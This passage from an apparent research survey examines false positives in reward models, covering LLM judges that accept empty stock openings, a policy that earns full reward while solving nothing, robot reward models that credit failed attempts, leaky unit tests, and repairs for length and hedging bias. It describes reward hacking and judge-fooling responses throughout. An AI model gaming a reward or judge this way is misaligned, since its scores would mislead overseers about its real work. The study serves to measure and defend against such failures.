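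Qwen looked like the most robust of the three until it was used to train a policy. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, was trained on the 2024 problems with this process reward model as its only source of reward. Within 100 steps, it learned to write one generic opening sentence and stop, and its reward reached 1.0 while its accuracy fell to 0%.

That sentence contained no mathematical claim and therefore no error, so a high score for the step was defensible. The false positive came from using the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. This rule gives full marks to a solution that attempts nothing, because such a solution has no wrong steps.

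With the small Skywork model, reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one problem out of 30. This policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the team rephrased the policy's solutions to the 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The original policy averaged 0.246, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but accuracy was so low that this part of the gain is unlikely to reflect much better reasoning.

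The policy could solve almost none of the problems, so it wrote few correct solutions for the reward model to favour. On easier problems, correct solutions would have competed with the empty and elaborate ones, and the outcome might have been less extreme.

### Generative reward models

A generative reward model can give false positives even when it reads the question and only has to decide whether the response agrees with a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy had learned to write a stock opening with no solution after it, so its responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept passing them. An ordinary policy can therefore learn to produce these false positives, unlike the gibberish that outscored GPT-5.

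The team then tested many judges with ten responses that had no content. Four were each a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were stock openings in various languages. The questions came from three mathematics benchmarks and two broader ones. None of the responses answers the question, so every acceptance is a false positive under the threshold definition.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest for one response on one benchmark |
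|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (trained verifier) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained verifier) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained verifier) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-32B (retrained by the team) | 0.8% | 5.4% |
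| Master-RM-7B (retrained by the team) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

For training, the last column matters more than the average, because a policy needs only one response that the judge accepts. General-Verifier rejected most of the ten responses but accepted one on 87% of AIME questions. The rates depend heavily on the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% on one of the broader benchmarks and 28.2% on AIME, whereas o1 accepted 17.6% on grade-school arithmetic and 0.4% on AIME. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better or worse.

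Among Qwen2.5 judges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the false-positive rate did not fall steadily with size. The smallest model had the lowest rate, but its verdicts agreed with human verdicts barely more often than expected by chance. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues do not establish why.

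Asking the judge to reason in writing did not reliably reduce false positives either. The test combined written reasoning with majority voting over five verdicts, so the two effects can't be separated. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The larger model's rate also varied by benchmark, falling from 51.4% to 5.3% on one of the broader benchmarks but rising from 87.6% to 95.5% on grade-school arithmetic.

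Voting has the same limitation as an ensemble whose members share an error. It reduces errors that a judge makes less than half the time, but increases those it makes more than half the time. If a judge accepts a bad response 30% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts accepts it 16% of the time. If the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the majority accepts it 68% of the time.

Hiding the question from the judge had a much larger effect. When Qwen2.5-72B saw only the response and the reference answer, its false positive rate on grade-school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees the question sometimes checks whether the reference answer is right instead of checking the response. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the broader NaturalReasoning benchmark, where judges often need the question to assess answers.

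To retrain the judges on empty solutions, the team had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as wrong. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary ones and checked that none of the ten test responses was among them. Master-RM-7B accepted only 0.1% of the test responses, so the training carried over to openings it had not seen.

Most of the improvement may have come from the ordinary examples. Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same language model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, accepted 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the original model. The comparison is rough because the trained verifiers used their own prompts.

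Rejecting empty responses is also much easier than rejecting plausible wrong ones. On the VerifyBench-Hard benchmark, Master-RM-7B agreed with the human labels 84.4% of the time and Multi-sub RM 82.5%, though these figures don't show how many of the errors were false positives.

### Visual reward models for robots

A visual reward model scores images of what the robot did, so a policy cannot earn reward just by writing fluently. But the model can still misinterpret the few frames it is given. In one attempt recorded in *RoboReward*, a robot arm that was supposed to pull out a drawer missed the handle and collapsed beside it. The drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics, gave the attempt 5 out of 5.

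The researchers asked the same model to describe the video. It correctly identified the drawer, the handle and the cans in the background. But it also wrote, incorrectly, that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled, as if it had filled in the usual ending. A few such examples aren't enough to tell how often this kind of error happens.

Datasets of robot videos contain mostly successful demonstrations, so reward models trained on them get few examples of failure. *RoboReward* created failures from the successful videos. It changed the instruction paired with a video, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. It also cut videos short, before the robot had finished the task.

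To test whether the artificial failures helped, the team trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model and measured how far their scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were from the correct ones. The average error was 0.85 points with both kinds of artificial failure, 1.08 without the shortened videos, and 1.45 without either kind. The three versions did about equally well on human-scored attempts from one type of robot, which already included natural failures. The artificial failures mainly helped with robots and scenes for which the team had no natural ones.

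An 8-billion-parameter version, RoboReward-8B, had the lowest average error of the 22 models tested, at 0.67 points, compared with 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. This measure treats scores that are too high and too low alike, so it is not a false-positive rate. The labels may also favour some models. GPT-5 mini planned the artificial failures and checked their labels, and the people who verified the test set could see its explanations. GPT-5 mini came second overall, at 0.69, but its error on the human-scored attempts alone was 0.86, slightly higher than that of the untuned model on which RoboReward-8B was built.

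The team then used the rewards to train a real robot, with 20 trials per result.

| Source of reward | Success at moving a toy | Success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate reward model produced the better policy, but success rates don't show which failures became more common. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, RoboReward-8B increased both success and wrong-object failures, even though its training data included instructions that named the wrong object.

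In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to place a nut on a peg. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, judged at every step whether the robot had succeeded. Over five runs the learned reward rose, but the robot never completed the task.

On clips from expert demonstrations, the judge accepted 5.3% of those that ended before the nut was in place, but only 0.6% of those in which the nut was in place. It was therefore more likely to reward an unfinished task than a finished one. The true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which Rad and colleagues call J, was about −0.05. Their theory predicts that wrong behaviour comes to dominate whenever J is below 0. The theory covers a different training method, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests why a low false-positive rate offered so little protection. The judge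 also scored every step, so the robot had many chances to collect a false reward in each episode.

The paper's method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction and leaves the judge itself unchanged. A second vision-language model reads the current instruction, a demonstration and some of the judge's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the proposal if it improves

true-negative rate + 0.01 × true-positive rate

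The small weight makes avoiding false positives far more important than recognising successes. On a task where a robot had to move a can, the false-positive rate fell from 26.1% to 0%, while the share of successes recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. On the nut-and-peg task, the false-positive rate fell to 0% and the share of successes recognised rose to 14.9%.

The program measured these rates on the same three demonstrations it used to choose the instruction. All three ended in success, so the only possible false positives were early verdicts on a robot that was about to succeed. None showed a robot picking up the wrong object or knocking the can over. A rate of 0% on such clips is therefore little evidence that a policy's failures will be judged correctly.

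Some of the new instructions also contain spurious criteria. One instruction for closing a box with its lid has the judge check whether the gripper has lifted the box off the table and whether a green dot is visible on top, but not whether the box is closed. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such wording reflects how the judge perceives the scene. Policies trained on this instruction did about as well as those trained on other versions, but a policy that learned to pick up an open box might also satisfy it.

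In simulation, the rewritten instructions raised success rates by up to 40%. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, they raised the success rate by 20% after about 100 episodes, to roughly the level achieved with a hand-written measure of success. So the instructions removed enough of the errors that mattered for these tasks to improve training, even though the remaining errors could not be identified from the demonstrations.

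In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a visual reward model to write out its reasoning at each step. Given an instruction and recent frames, the model describes what has changed and whether the change helps, and estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100. The training data included 1.2 million such explanations from about 41,000 videos.

Many videos showed robots doing badly. In simulation, the team made these by adding random movements to expert demonstrations. For real videos, they played some sections backwards, so that an object moved away from its goal. The reversals also address a likely spurious feature, which is how late a frame comes in the video. The team had no direct measure of progress in real videos and used elapsed time instead, so without reversals a reward model could have scored well by giving later frames more reward.

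The model also receives its own previous estimate, so a false report of progress could carry over into the next step. The team sometimes withheld the estimate during training to keep the model from depending on it too much.

Robots that began with random movements and received their only reward from SOLE-R1 succeeded on 24 of 40 tasks, against fewer than 10 with strong alternatives such as GPT-5. Schroeder and colleagues also report that SOLE-R1 was much more resistant to reward hacking. The number of successful tasks alone does not establish this, because a robot can fail either because it lacks a useful signal or because it exploits a false one. A reward that stays near zero throughout training suggests a weak signal, while a high reward without success suggests false positives. These failures need different fixes, so researchers should report them separately.

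### Verifiers

Unit tests run the program and check its output, so confident wording and tidy formatting don't affect the reward. False positives arise when the tests leave something out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a July 2026 study with a preregistered analysis plan, compared the weak test suite that supplied the reward with a stronger one.

Of the programs that earned reward, 8.82% failed the stronger test suite. The audit confirmed only about 48% of these failures as wrong code, so confirmed errors made up about 4.2% of rewarded programs (3.2% to 5.3%, counting only the audit's uncertainty).

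Among the failures that the audit did not confirm, those caused by a faulty test or a disallowed input are not evidence against the program. Timeouts are harder to classify because a slow program may be correct. Whether it should be rewarded depends on whether the task required speed.

The audit's interval, 36% to 61%, is wide for 2,821 programs. If the programs were independent, the interval would extend less than 2 points on either side. They probably came in groups that failed for the same reason, such as many solutions to one problem with a missing test. If so, repairing a few tests might remove a large share of the errors.

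We cannot tell from these figures whether the policy learned to exploit the weak tests. A policy that wrote the same proportion of wrong programs throughout training would also collect some false rewards, because some of those programs would pass. If the policy had learned to exploit the tests, the proportion of confirmed errors would rise during training or end up higher than in a policy trained on the stronger suite. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, leaky unit tests did not reduce accuracy on new problems. That result would be consistent with the tests accepting wrong programs the policy would have written anyway, with little harmful learning.

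### Why the error rates do not give a ranking

| Design | Measured result | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble (WARM) | Scored the keyword version higher in 96.8% of pairs | Hahm and colleagues: deliberately skewed training data, pairs with similar content |
| Process reward model (Skywork, 1.5B) | Score of flawed solutions rose from 0.31 to 0.92 | *Reward Under Attack*: 100 optimised tokens, eight new solutions |
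| Process reward model (Qwen, 7B) | Reward of 1.0 with 0% accuracy | *Reward Under Attack*: policy training on problems that were too hard for the policy |
| General-purpose language model judges | Accepted 6.0% to 80.6% of empty responses | Zhao and colleagues: ten responses, five benchmarks, reference answers supplied |
| Retrained language model judges | Accepted 0.1% and 0.8% of empty responses | Zhao and colleagues: the same ten responses and five benchmarks |
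| Visual reward model (RoboReward-8B) | Average error of 0.67 points in either direction | *RoboReward*: 2,831 attempts scored from 1 to 5 |
| Visual reward model (Qwen3-VL-8B) | Accepted 26.1% of unfinished clips, then 0% with a new instruction | Gumbsch and colleagues: three successful demonstrations of moving a can |
| Visual reward model (SOLE-R1) | Training succeeded on 24 of 40 tasks | Schroeder and colleagues: robots starting from random movements |
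| Verifier (weak unit tests) | About 4.2% of rewarded programs confirmed wrong | *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*: programs from policy training, with an audit |

The 6.0% for o1 is a share of bad responses, while the 4.2% for unit tests is a share of rewarded responses, so the lower figure doesn't mean that unit tests are safer. The share of rewarded responses also depends on how often the policy is right, as does the ceiling on best-of-N.

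The inputs differ just as much, from a punctuation mark that is obviously not a solution to a program that fails on one unusual input but may look correct to an expert. A judge could reject every empty response and still accept most programs of that kind. The amount of optimisation also matters. Qwen's process reward model resisted a search for tokens but gave full reward to a policy that solved nothing.

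Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. Zhao and colleagues gave every judge the same ten responses, and Schroeder and colleagues trained robots on the same tasks with different reward models. Comparing kinds of reward model this way would require a task that several kinds can score, such as programming. Unit tests, a language model judge and an ensemble could each train a copy of the same policy, and a stricter test suite could check the results.

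## What repairs remove and what they leave

Every design in the comparison had false positives, so developers also need ways to repair a reward model after they find them. A repair can remove a false positive, shift it to another feature, or turn it into the opposite error. Benchmark accuracy may barely change in any of these cases, so developers need more specific tests to tell them apart.

### Length bias and its reversal

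*One Bias After Another* measured several biases in five reward models. Four are recent: AllenAI-Llama-8B, two Skywork models based on Qwen, and Skywork-Llama-8B, in which Wang and colleagues found the triple-space bias. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The length test used the padded mathematics answers described earlier. Llama-3.1-8B attempted each question 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect attempt. The correct attempts averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer equally often whether it is short or padded.

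DeBERTa chose the correct answer 83.7% of the time when it was long but 49.5% of the time when it was short, no better than guessing. All four newer models showed the opposite pattern. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, chose the correct answer 81.2% of the time when it was short and 56.2% when it was long. Developers had curated these models' training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the paper concludes that such efforts can overcorrect. The old and new models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that curation caused the reversal.

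If curation caused the reversal, it changed which wrong answers the models overrate. The newer models overrate concise wrong answers, while DeBERTa presumably overrates padded ones, although the test did not include any.

### Confident and hedged answers

For answers that express uncertainty, the paper requires this order:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct but hedged) ≥ r(wrong but hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

A wrong answer that expresses uncertainty does less harm than one that sounds certain, but no wrong answer should score higher than a correct one. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to hedge answers, and used four benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

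Correct answers beat wrong ones 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer was hedged. The reward models also usually scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. On mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher in only 0.7% of cases. The main exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored it higher in 62.6% of cases on one general-knowledge benchmark.

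### Removing a direction

The paper's repair changes the numbers inside the reward model without retraining it. Just before the final layer computes a score, the reward model represents the response as a list of numbers, h. To find a direction for length, the researchers average h over long correct answers, subtract the average over short ones, and scale the difference to length 1. The result is a vector p. They then replace h with

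h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p. With α = 1, the repair removes that component completely, and the final layer scores what remains. If the final layer is linear with weights w, the score changes by −α(w · p)(p · h). The repair therefore has little effect if the score barely depended on that direction.

The table shows the results before and after the repair, with α = 1. The first two columns show how often the correct answer scored higher than the wrong one. The last column shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the correct answer was hedged.

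| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Loss from hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

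The repair removed most of the length gap for every model except Skywork-Llama-8B, where the gap fell only from 7.5 to 5.5 points. DeBERTa lost its length bias but then performed no better than chance, because its earlier accuracy had depended on length.

The repair almost eliminated the hedging penalty but introduced some of the opposite error. On mathematics questions it could answer, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one 100% of the time before the repair, but only 59.9% of the time afterward. A policy trained on the repaired scores would be rewarded less consistently for stating correct answers plainly.

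The right repair strength also varies between models. Another test measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for higher stated confidence on a question and its ability to answer that question itself. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The full repair removed useful information from Skywork-Llama-8B, whose confidence judgements were already partly sound, while a half-strength repair left its correlation at 0.35.

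The researchers also found that reward models favour answers in certain positions in a list of options. The same repair significantly reduced this bias in three of the five models.

Removing the length, position and hedging directions together had little effect on general accuracy, lowering the average score on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The length repair also worked when the reward models chose among 64 answers to new mathematics questions. The average correlation between length and reward within each question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. For open-ended prompts, the researchers built a new length direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

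The repair can also shrink the scores. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2 points. Dividing every score by four doesn't change which response best-of-N picks, but under a KL penalty it has the same effect as multiplying β by four. Unless developers adjust β, some of the apparent benefit in training could therefore come from weaker optimisation.

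### Sycophancy and familiar styles

The repair did not work well for sycophancy. The researchers took questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models still favoured agreeing with it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this error without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

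This may be because the directions for agreement and correctness overlap. If the cosine between them is c, removing agreement leaves √(1 − c²) of the correctness direction. When c is 0.8, the repair removes 40% of the signal for correctness. Length and correctness apparently overlap much less on mathematics questions, since removing the length direction barely changed accuracy on the short answers.

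The paper also found that rewards depend on how closely a response resembles the writing of particular language models. For each of ten language models, the researchers calculated the probability it assigned to a response relative to the other nine. The absolute correlation between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. The paper argues that no single direction can remove this preference, because style is mixed up with content. Some of the correlation may be legitimate, if the language models whose style earns more reward tend to write better answers.

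### A length penalty that made answers worse

*Reward Bias Substitution*, a May 2026 paper that shares three authors with *One Bias After Another*, studies what a policy does after developers suppress one bias. Spurious features often correlate with one another, so a policy that can no longer gain reward through one may use another.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B against Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in a response. They did four runs for each value of λ (0, 4 and 8).

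| Measure after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

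The earlier hedging results offer a plausible mechanism. Hedges use extra words, and Skywork-Llama-8B penalised them heavily, so dropping them both shortens the response and raises its reward. But the 15-point loss of accuracy is much larger than the 0.04 rise in confidence. The length penalty might have reduced accuracy directly, for example by cutting reasoning that a small model needs. The runs without the length penalty show that it caused the damage, but not how. Repeating the experiment with a reward model that doesn't penalise hedging would help to separate these explanations.

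Part of the link between length and reward is legitimate, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Suppose that, of the 0.85 points per unit of length in the earlier example, 0.5 reflects useful content and 0.35 reflects padding. Subtracting all 0.85 underrates a thorough answer. Subtracting 0.35 is right on average, but any fixed deduction penalizes useful detail as much as padding of the same length. *Reward Bias Substitution* makes the same distinction. Developers can scale down a correction that is too strong, but scaling generally cannot restore the informative part of a feature they have removed.

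A length penalty could also favour flattery. The researchers studied 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

### Repairs that look successful on a test set

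A repair can remove a correlation across a whole test set and create one among the answers to each prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, both scoring 2, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words, both scoring 4. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a linear fit to all four answers gives 0.8 more points per 100 words. Subtracting this trend leaves the longer answer to each prompt 0.8 points below the shorter one. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so the original trend would not have affected it, but after the repair it picks the shorter answer.

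A published method that subtracts a fitted curve for length showed a similar problem in tests. On a set of open-ended prompts, it reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, all four newer reward models ended with a negative correlation, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the repair. On mathematics, all five reward models ended with a positive correlation. The direction-removal method improved the selected responses for four of the five reward models on open-ended prompts.

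The paper proves that scores on a fixed test set can't always distinguish a good repair from a harmful one. Its proof pairs one repaired reward model with four different starting policies. With the first policy, the repair succeeds without side effects. With the other three, it either succeeds but increases another bias, replaces the original bias with another for no gain, or overcorrects. All test-set scores are the same in the four cases, even if the scorer knows the true reward, because the test responses don't depend on the starting policy. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

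To detect the difference, developers can optimise a policy with the reward model before and after the repair, then compare the true reward and other spurious features. The researchers recommend using two or more starting policies and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough to establish a clean success. Twelve showed that true reward improved under optimisation, but did not track enough other features to tell whether any had got worse.

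### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training uses a second system to search for errors, then trains the reward model on what it finds. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced Adv-RM, the search mentioned earlier that looks for responses on which reward models disagree. The attacker is a policy trained with this reward:

- R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above T
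- R₁ − C, otherwise

Here R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from another reward model, and T is the average R₁ for ordinary responses to the same prompt. The constant C keeps the reward in the second case always below the reward in the first. In the experiments, λ ranged from 8 to 12, so once a response scores above T, the attacker gains most by lowering R₂.

Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data and retrain it from scratch with its usual Bradley-Terry objective. Each pair has an ordinary response as the preferred one and an attack as the rejected one. No one labels these pairs by hand. In a separate test on three large reward models, human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks had fooled the reward model, so a few of the automatic labels are probably wrong.

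On real preference data, policies trained with the retrained reward models stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. In a synthetic experiment, retraining the reward models only slightly raised the best quality that policies reached. The method therefore mainly made training less likely to go wrong, and it took about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

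After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer succeeded. Bukharin and colleagues tested the retrained models only with their own attack, so a different one might still find errors. Policies could also be trained for longer against the retrained models, which is some evidence of wider protection, because an ordinary policy is trained to get high reward, not to make reward models disagree.

The errors varied widely between reward models. One of the large models gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and another to text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. Adding far more than 1,000 attack examples made the final policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

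### An attacker for reasoning steps

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained an attacker and a process reward model together. The attacker, called the generator, rewrites a correct step of a mathematical solution to contain an error. The reward model then judges whether the rewritten step is correct.

| Rewritten step | Verdict | Generator's reward | Reward model's reward |
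|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

Training alternates between the generator and the reward model, with five updates each. Half of the reward model's training steps come from correct solutions, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model still detects old errors.

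A program decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing it with a reference solution. If the program marks a valid alternative as wrong, the generator earns a point whenever the reward model accepts that step, and the reward model learns to reject correct reasoning. The generator may therefore exploit the program's errors as well as the reward model's. Even so, on steps labelled by people, the finished reward model had the best precision and recall of the methods compared, so the program's errors did not obviously harm it.

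Juneja and colleagues report that their reward model improved solvers' accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest trained alternative, and by 5.3 points on JEEBench, a benchmark unlike the training data. Averaging the individual results in their paper gives smaller gains of about 2.3 and 3.1 points. On MATH500, which resembles the training data, their model was equal to the alternative or slightly worse.

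The reward model also worked for training a policy. Gemma-3-12B trained with it reached 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% using the alternative process reward model and 80.0% using rewards for correct final answers. Accuracy also rose on the other four benchmarks, so the policy did not start producing the kind of empty or elaborate solutions described in *Reward Under Attack*. The main experiments did not include a new adversarial search against the finished reward model.

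The reward model still sometimes accepted theorems applied where their conditions did not hold, such as the alternating series test used on a series that does not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect these errors remain because the generator rarely made this kind of mistake. Making the generator larger improved results more than making the reward model larger, which fits that explanation.

### Stricter acceptance thresholds

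Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and require a higher score before accepting a response. *VLAW* compared the reward model's original yes-or-no verdicts on 40 robot attempts with labels assigned by hand.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 15 | 7 |
| Failed attempts | 8 | 10 |

The reward model accepted 44% of the failures and rejected 32% of the successes. By the earlier formula, acceptance multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.5. The 0.8 threshold removed a substantial part of these false positives.

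If the original verdict was whichever answer the reward model gave the higher probability, a higher threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so false negatives would stay at seven or increase. Suppose the new threshold rejected six of the eight false positives and five of the 15 recognised successes. Only two of the 12 accepted attempts would then be failures, but the reward model would reject 12 of the 22 successes, or 55%. The odds of success would be about four times as high for accepted attempts as for all attempts.

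Raising the reward model's threshold can be worthwhile for *VLAW*, even if it rejects some successes along with the false positives. *VLAW* generates 500 simulated attempts per task and trains the policy only on those the reward model accepts, so it can generate more attempts to replace the lost successes. Those successes still matter, since using 250 simulated attempts instead of 500 made the policy worse on a drawing task. Generating more attempts won't help if the reward model consistently rejects one way of succeeding. A higher threshold also leaves the most confident false positives in place.

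### Whether repair is converging

Some evidence suggests that repair is converging, with errors getting smaller and little accuracy lost. The four newer reward models in *One Bias After Another* had smaller length gaps than DeBERTa and agreed less often with users who were wrong. Removing several biases at once lowered benchmark accuracy by less than a point. Adversarial training stopped one attack after two rounds and let policies train for longer. If the remaining errors become harder to find and policies seldom reach them, developers could eventually make a reward model reliable enough for a particular use.

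The argument against convergence is that repairs often change which errors remain. The length bias reversed in the newer models, and their hedging penalty was more than twice DeBERTa's, although DeBERTa's accuracy was already too low to fall much. A length penalty made a policy less accurate and more confident. Broader retraining has not clearly solved the problem either. Targeted examples from He and colleagues gained only about 2.5 points over ordinary data, and Pathmanathan and Huang did not directly test whether retraining on REFORM's failures reduced false positives.

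Most of the favourable results measure the error a repair targeted, while many of the unfavourable ones measure something else. Known errors could therefore keep shrinking while new ones appear at the same rate. A separate team could test this by attacking successive versions of a reward model with searches its developers had not used, and by training several policies on each version. Repair would be converging if the team needed more effort each time to find a false positive, and the policies lost less true reward without becoming more biased in other ways.
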